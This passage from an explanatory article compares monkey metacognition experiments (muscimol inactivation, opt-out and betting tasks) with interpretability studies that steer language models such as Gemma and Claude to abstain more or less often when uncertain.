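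The paper reports only how often steered Gemma 4 abstained, so we don't know whether the extra abstentions coincided with wrong answers. Gemma 4 also had little metacognitive sensitivity to lose, because its abstentions were almost unrelated to its errors before steering (phi = 0.04). By contrast, the monkeys' bets in the 2017 experiment tracked their accuracy well above chance before the injections.

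### A default of "can't answer"

Other researchers have looked for what produces the disclaimer. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic's plain-language introduction to research on how its Claude models work internally, describes one such study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers found activity corresponding to "can't answer the question" that is on by default when the model replies as an assistant. When a question concerns a name the model recognises, such as Michael Jordan, activity representing the familiar name suppresses this default and the model answers. By changing these signals, the researchers could make the model decline questions it could answer, or respond as if it knew things it didn't.

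A model can recognise a name without knowing the answer. In one case, the model knew of a researcher but not of any paper that researcher had written. The familiar name seems to have switched off the default, and the model made up an answer. The mechanism may be a guess about which subjects the model is likely to know, which would be a weak form of self-monitoring. It resembles the cue learning that could explain why monkeys decline tests after long delays.

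In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues found related signals in the small Gemma 2 models. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got them all wrong. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's activity into simpler components, to look for components that were active almost only for known names or almost only for unknown ones. The best components distinguished known from unknown names in all four categories.

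These components came from the version of the model without chat training, but they also affected the chat version. Strengthening the "unknown" component made the 2B model decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, and could make it decline a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the "known" component made the model decline slightly less often, and in one example it invented facts about a player who doesn't exist. Random components served as a control, much as saline injections do in inactivation studies. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that chat training taught the model to decline based on an existing signal of familiarity. If so, a habit learned in training and an internal signal of ignorance would both contribute when the model says "I don't know".

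The "unknown" component also interfered with recall. When the model answers a question about a player, parts of the network attend to the name and pass the associated facts forward. Strengthening the component suppressed that attention, so the model may decline because it can no longer retrieve the fact, rather than because it has lost confidence in a fact it still has. The closest monkey result is that silencing the lateral geniculate nucleus impaired both categorisation and opting out.

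The intervention was also much stronger than in Kumaran's experiments. Ferrando's team added vectors about twice the usual size of the model's activity, compared with at most 6% of that size in Kumaran's experiments on Gemma 3 and 12% on Gemma 4. The methods differ in other ways, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but a very large addition is more likely to disturb unrelated processes.

### An agent that kept its accuracy

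*Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?* (2025) reports the missing control in a much simpler artificial agent. Removing the agent's "self-model", a component that supplies information for its confidence ratings, left task accuracy largely unchanged, but the ratings no longer distinguished right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.50).

The paper compares this to human blindsight. The prefrontal injections in monkeys are a better match, since nobody asked the agent whether it had detected a stimulus. Even that comparison is limited, because after the removal the agent gave the same confidence, about 0.54, on every trial, while the monkeys still placed both high and low bets after their injections. A constant rating can't separate right answers from wrong ones, so the agent's result follows almost directly from removing the component that made its ratings vary.

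A lesion to the agent's shared workspace, through which its parts exchange information, also reduced its confidence ratings to chance. So, as with Webb's damaged image network, uninformative confidence ratings don't show that the damage was in the part that computes confidence.

### Monkeys and models side by side

| | Monkeys, pulvinar (Komura and colleagues) | Monkeys, areas 9 and 6 (Miyamoto and colleagues, 2017) | Gemma 3 (Kumaran and colleagues) | Gemma 4 (Kumaran) |
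|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Muscimol silenced neurons | Muscimol silenced neurons | Added a vector before the choice to answer or abstain | Added a vector after the answer, before the choice to commit or abstain |
| What changed | More escapes, for patches on one side | Bets matched accuracy less well, for different pictures at each site | Abstention, between 7.0% and 66.5% | Abstention, mainly upwards |
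| What stayed the same | Accuracy of categorisation | Recognition, with no significant change | Unknown, without a forced-answer test | The answers, because they were already fixed |
| Confidence level | Fell | No clear change | Moved strongly in both directions | Fell with low-confidence steering |
| Metacognitive sensitivity | Unknown | Fell | Not measured directly; extra caution brought little or no gain in accuracy | Unknown, and very low to begin with |
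| How the subject learned to report | Juice rewards | Five months of training with juice and time-outs | General training on text, then an instruction in the prompt | General training on text, then an instruction in the prompt |
| Controls | Patches on the other side; injections in the LGN | Saline; days without injections; a second site | No steering; the reversed vector | No steering; the reversed vector; a vector for answer probability |

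The pulvinar and Gemma 3 experiments have the most in common. In both, researchers found internal activity that varied with the subject's willingness to commit, intervened on it, and changed how often the subject opted out. Each change was also in the direction expected from the earlier recordings.

Claude's default of declining to answer provides another parallel. If recognising a name suppresses that default, then weakening the recognition should make Claude decline questions it could otherwise answer. Similarly, the pulvinar result would make sense if strong pulvinar activity normally suppressed the escape response. This similarity concerns only how a decision might be organised, so it doesn't require the model to have anything like a brain area or an experience of doubt.

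The two results also should not be equated, because they come from different kinds of test. Muscimol removes normal activity, so it tests whether the monkey needs that activity to behave as usual. Steering adds activity, which shows that pushing in some direction is enough to change the output, even if the model seldom relies on that direction without steering. Ferrando's test is the closest to silencing. The researchers altered the model so that no part of it could write to the "unknown" direction, and it then declined far less often, so this direction seems to contribute to its ordinary refusals.

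A monkey's choice to decline a test is also easier to interpret than a model's abstention. The monkey has learned over many trials that it loses juice when it declines a test it would have passed, so its choice has a known relation to its chance of being right, at least under the payoffs it was trained on. The models received no reward or penalty in these experiments, and small changes in wording altered how often they abstained. A model's abstention may also mean that it accepted a false warning about the options.

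The pulvinar and Gemma 3 results can reasonably be compared as changes in confidence level, although nobody tested whether steered Gemma could still answer. The comparison with the 2017 injections is much weaker, because those injections made the monkeys' bets less informative about their accuracy, and none of the steering experiments measured whether a language model's disclaimers changed in the same way.
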